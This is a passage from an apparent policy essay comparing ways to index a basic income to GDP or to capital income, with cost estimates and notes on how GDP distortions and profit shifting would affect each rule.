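After tenfold growth, both intermediate rules roughly triple the payment while reducing its cost to between 3 and 4 percent of GDP. A tax on natural resources could cover that cost if those resources still earn 5 percent of income. The floor plus a smaller share always costs at least 2.2 percent of GDP, so it pays more than the square-root rule once GDP has grown more than 16-fold.

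The floor protects people better in a recession and is easier to explain to voters. The square-root rule is less sensitive to errors in GDP. If companies moved patents into the country and raised measured GDP by 25 percent, as happened in Ireland, a payment fixed as a share of GDP would also rise by 25 percent, but one that followed the square root would rise by about 12 percent. The exact numbers in both rules have no scientific basis. Lawmakers would set the added share according to how much of the boom they think everyone is owed beyond a minimum.

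Governments could also index the basic income to income from capital, which Growiec and colleagues recommend in combination with capital taxes. In the United States, capital's share of income was 42 percent in 2023, so a transfer of 11 percent of GDP equals about 26 percent of capital income. If capital's share rose to 90 percent, the same rule would pay out nearly 24 percent of GDP. People would receive more as their wages became less important, and the payment would keep pace with the tax base that funded it. But companies can disguise profits or shift them abroad, so the reliability of the basic income would depend on how well the tax authority could find them.
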